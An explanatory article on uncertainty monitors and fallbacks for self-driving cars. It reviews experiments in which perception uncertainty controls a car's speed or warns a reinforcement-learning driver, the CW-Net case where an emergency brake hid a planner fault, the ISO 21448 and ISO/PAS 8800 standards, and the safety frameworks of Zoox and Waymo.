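On an ordinary track, the car drove at nearly the requested speed for the first 35 seconds, then slowed briefly at some of the more complex turns. Later in the run, high entropy almost stopped it several times. On a track with fallen and randomly placed cones, it slowed for much longer and often nearly stopped.

The experiment shows that an uncertainty estimate can control a real car's speed, which most perception studies don't test. It's unclear whether the car drove more safely, because Manchingal and colleagues don't report its lap times or how often it crashed or left the track. They compared the classifiers only on stored images, not while driving, so a car that always drove a little slower might have done just as well. The near-stops on the ordinary track would be a serious problem in traffic. The classifier classifies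 the layout of the track, not the objects on it, so a mattress beside a clearly marked bend might leave its entropy unchanged.

### A driver told what it can't see

*Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a warning helps a software driver trained by reinforcement learning. In the CARLA simulator, the driver had to cover 150 metres of straight road behind two cars that braked periodically. It controlled only the throttle and brake. It received a coarse overhead map of the road, 4 cells by 25, and measurements such as its own speed.

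The researchers made this view unreliable by deleting cars from the map. They hid the nearest car in front, the car behind, both cars in front, or all three. In the mixed test, the view switched at random between these four cases and a correct view, each lasting 50 to 400 simulation steps.

They trained three drivers for two million steps each:

- One saw every car during training.
- An uninformed driver trained with the mixed deletions but received no warning.
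- An informed driver trained with the same deletions and received four extra numbers that identified which cars were hidden.

The informed driver effectively had a perfect evaluator. Its warning was more specific than an ordinary flag because it showed where the map was wrong.

At each step, the reward was the progress towards the finish multiplied by a factor that fell from 5 to 3 over the time limit, so early progress counted more. A driver gained an extra 100 points for finishing and lost 50 for colliding or running out of time. Each driver then completed 60 mixed test runs.

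| Mixed test | Trained with a correct view | Uninformed | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs finished | 0% | 58% | 33% |
| Average distance driven | 53 m | 133 m | 116 m |
| Average length of a run | 552 steps | 3,818 steps | 2,516 steps |
| Share of actions that were braking | 22% | 70% | 57% |
| Average distance to the car in front | 23 m | 38 m | 29 m |

The uninformed driver learned to be cautious all the time, while the informed driver braked less, followed more closely and adapted to the warning. In one run, the informed driver narrowed the gap when told that its view was correct and slowly widened it when cars were hidden. Grabowsky and colleagues conclude that the informed driver generally completes its task faster while accounting for risk.

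The completion rates don't support such a favourable reading. The informed driver's completion rate was 25 percentage points lower, and its average reward was 16% lower. Its runs were shorter partly because a collision ends a run. They averaged 2,516 steps against a limit of 7,500, so no more than about a third can have timed out. Two thirds failed, so at least a third must have ended early, almost certainly in collisions. Even with a correct view throughout the test, the informed driver finished 60% of its runs, compared with 70% for the uninformed one and 85% for the one trained with a correct view. When the researchers hid the nearest car in front for the whole run, the uninformed driver finished 3% of its runs and the informed one finished none.

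A 25-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance with 60 runs per driver. But the test compares only one trained driver of each kind, and another round of training could give a different result. The informed driver also had to learn what four extra inputs meant in the same number of training steps, so longer training might help it.

The reward may be a larger problem because it penalizes a collision and running out of time equally, so a safe stop that lasts too long counts as badly as a crash. For a real car, stopping too long is much better than crashing. A much higher penalty for collisions might have led the informed driver to use its warnings more carefully, but the experiment didn't test this.

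Neither of these experiments shows that a warning reduces collisions. Guerin and colleagues' braking monitor did reduce them in CARLA, but it also greatly reduced the car's availability.

### The cyclist the planner ignored

A case from a test track shows how a separate backup can protect a car when its main planner fails. It comes from *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, a study by researchers at MIT and Motional published in Nature in September 2026. The researchers developed CW-Net, a module inside a neural network planner that translates the planner's internal calculations into concepts such as "close to cyclist". The last part of the planner has to use these concepts to choose a path, so the concepts on the display also influence the driving.

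A Motional test car repeatedly stopped as it approached a cyclist. The safety driver assumed the planner had responded to the cyclist, but CW-Net's display indicated otherwise. According to MIT AeroAstro's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the planner had chosen a path that would have caused a collision, and the car stopped only because emergency braking took over when it got too close.

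*Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), a Motional engineer's account, adds that the car as a whole had detected the cyclist correctly, but that the experimental planner, an earlier version with known gaps, wasn't basing its decisions on the cyclist. If so, an evaluator that checked only the perception output would have correctly accepted it and would not have flagged the planner's mistake. The emergency brake caught the mistake because it responded to an imminent collision, whatever the cause.

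The backup also hid the fault, because each stop would have counted as a success even though the car was relying on its last layer of protection. Once the display showed the problem, the safety driver became more careful around the cyclist. A robotaxi without a steering wheel has no safety driver, so engineers would have to learn about the problem before the car carried passengers.

In another test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the safety driver blamed the cone. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. CW-Net showed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle that wasn't there. A backup that only adds braking would not have helped here, because the planner's error was braking.

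### What the safety standards require

The older car safety standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a computer fault. A network that runs as designed but labels a mattress "car" has not malfunctioned in this sense. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It calls this kind of weakness a functional insufficiency, the term the head of NHTSA used in the letter about emergency scenes.

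ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers must find the conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour, improve the system, and show that the remaining risk from known scenarios is acceptable. They also need evidence that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is low enough, and they must keep looking for new ones after the car goes into service. A scenario involving an unfamiliar object is typically unknown until someone records and labels it.

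ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds requirements for AI components. Developers have to derive the AI system's safety requirements from the vehicle's, show that the training and test data suit the task, analyse how the AI can fail, and monitor it in operation. They then use this evidence to argue that the system is acceptably safe. Neither document sets a maximum miss rate for an evaluator, so developers have to derive and justify one themselves.

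That calculation has to include the fallback. Suppose a car without an evaluator would hit one unfamiliar object every million miles. The evaluator flags such objects 60% of the time, and the fallback prevents a crash in 80% of those cases, which prevents 0.48 crashes per million miles. Suppose the evaluator also raises 1,000 false flags over that distance. If the car brakes hard each time and one in 1,000 of those stops causes a rear-end collision, this adds one crash, more than the system prevents. If the car only eases off and this causes a collision once in 100,000 times, it adds 0.01 crashes. The same evaluator can make a car safer or more dangerous, depending on the fallback.

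### How Zoox estimates risk

In August 2026, Zoox published the framework it uses to decide whether its robotaxi is safe enough. Its main measure is the estimated rate of potential collisions, injuries and deaths, expressed in miles per event. Zoox estimates it as follows:

1. Engineers analyse what could go wrong in the driving software, the vehicle and the company's operations, including remote assistance.
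2. Simulations search for situations in which a collision is most likely and test variations of them. Zoox then weights the results by how often its fleet meets such situations.
3. Zoox replays recorded drives through new software, tests scenes that are hard to simulate on a closed course, and drives the software on public roads in test vehicles with human drivers.
4. It adds the risks from all three areas and compares the total with a target based on human crash data, adjusted for the types of road its cars use.

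Zoox repeats the assessment before any software, hardware or operational change that affects safety. It admits that a measure based on severity and likelihood can't adequately cover rare situations, so it keeps a separate set of simulated emergencies in which the robotaxi must do at least as well as an ordinary human driver.

The framework gives no figures for unfamiliar objects, such as how often the car meets them, how many it misses or how much they add to the total risk. It mentions ISO 26262 but not ISO 21448 or ISO/PAS 8800. The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) points out that Zoox also withholds the fleet's current overall result and doesn't say how much safer than a human driver "significantly safer" means. Axios notes that the framework reflects the company's own method and assumptions and isn't an independent certification.

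Weighting simulations by real driving is sensible for common situations but weak for unfamiliar objects. Zoox's fleet had driven about three million miles by August. An object that appears on average once in ten million miles has a 74% chance of not appearing in those three million, so the records usually couldn't be used to estimate how common it is. The separate set of emergencies helps only if someone thought to include the object or something like it.

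Waymo (2025) uses twelve criteria to judge whether its system is ready for the road, because it holds that no single measure can establish safety. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities, counting crashes that people would typically report to the police. That is strong evidence for the whole system, but it doesn't show how much any monitor contributes. Developers could measure that by running the same car through the same simulated scenes with the monitor on and off, and counting both the crashes the monitor prevents and those its fallback causes.
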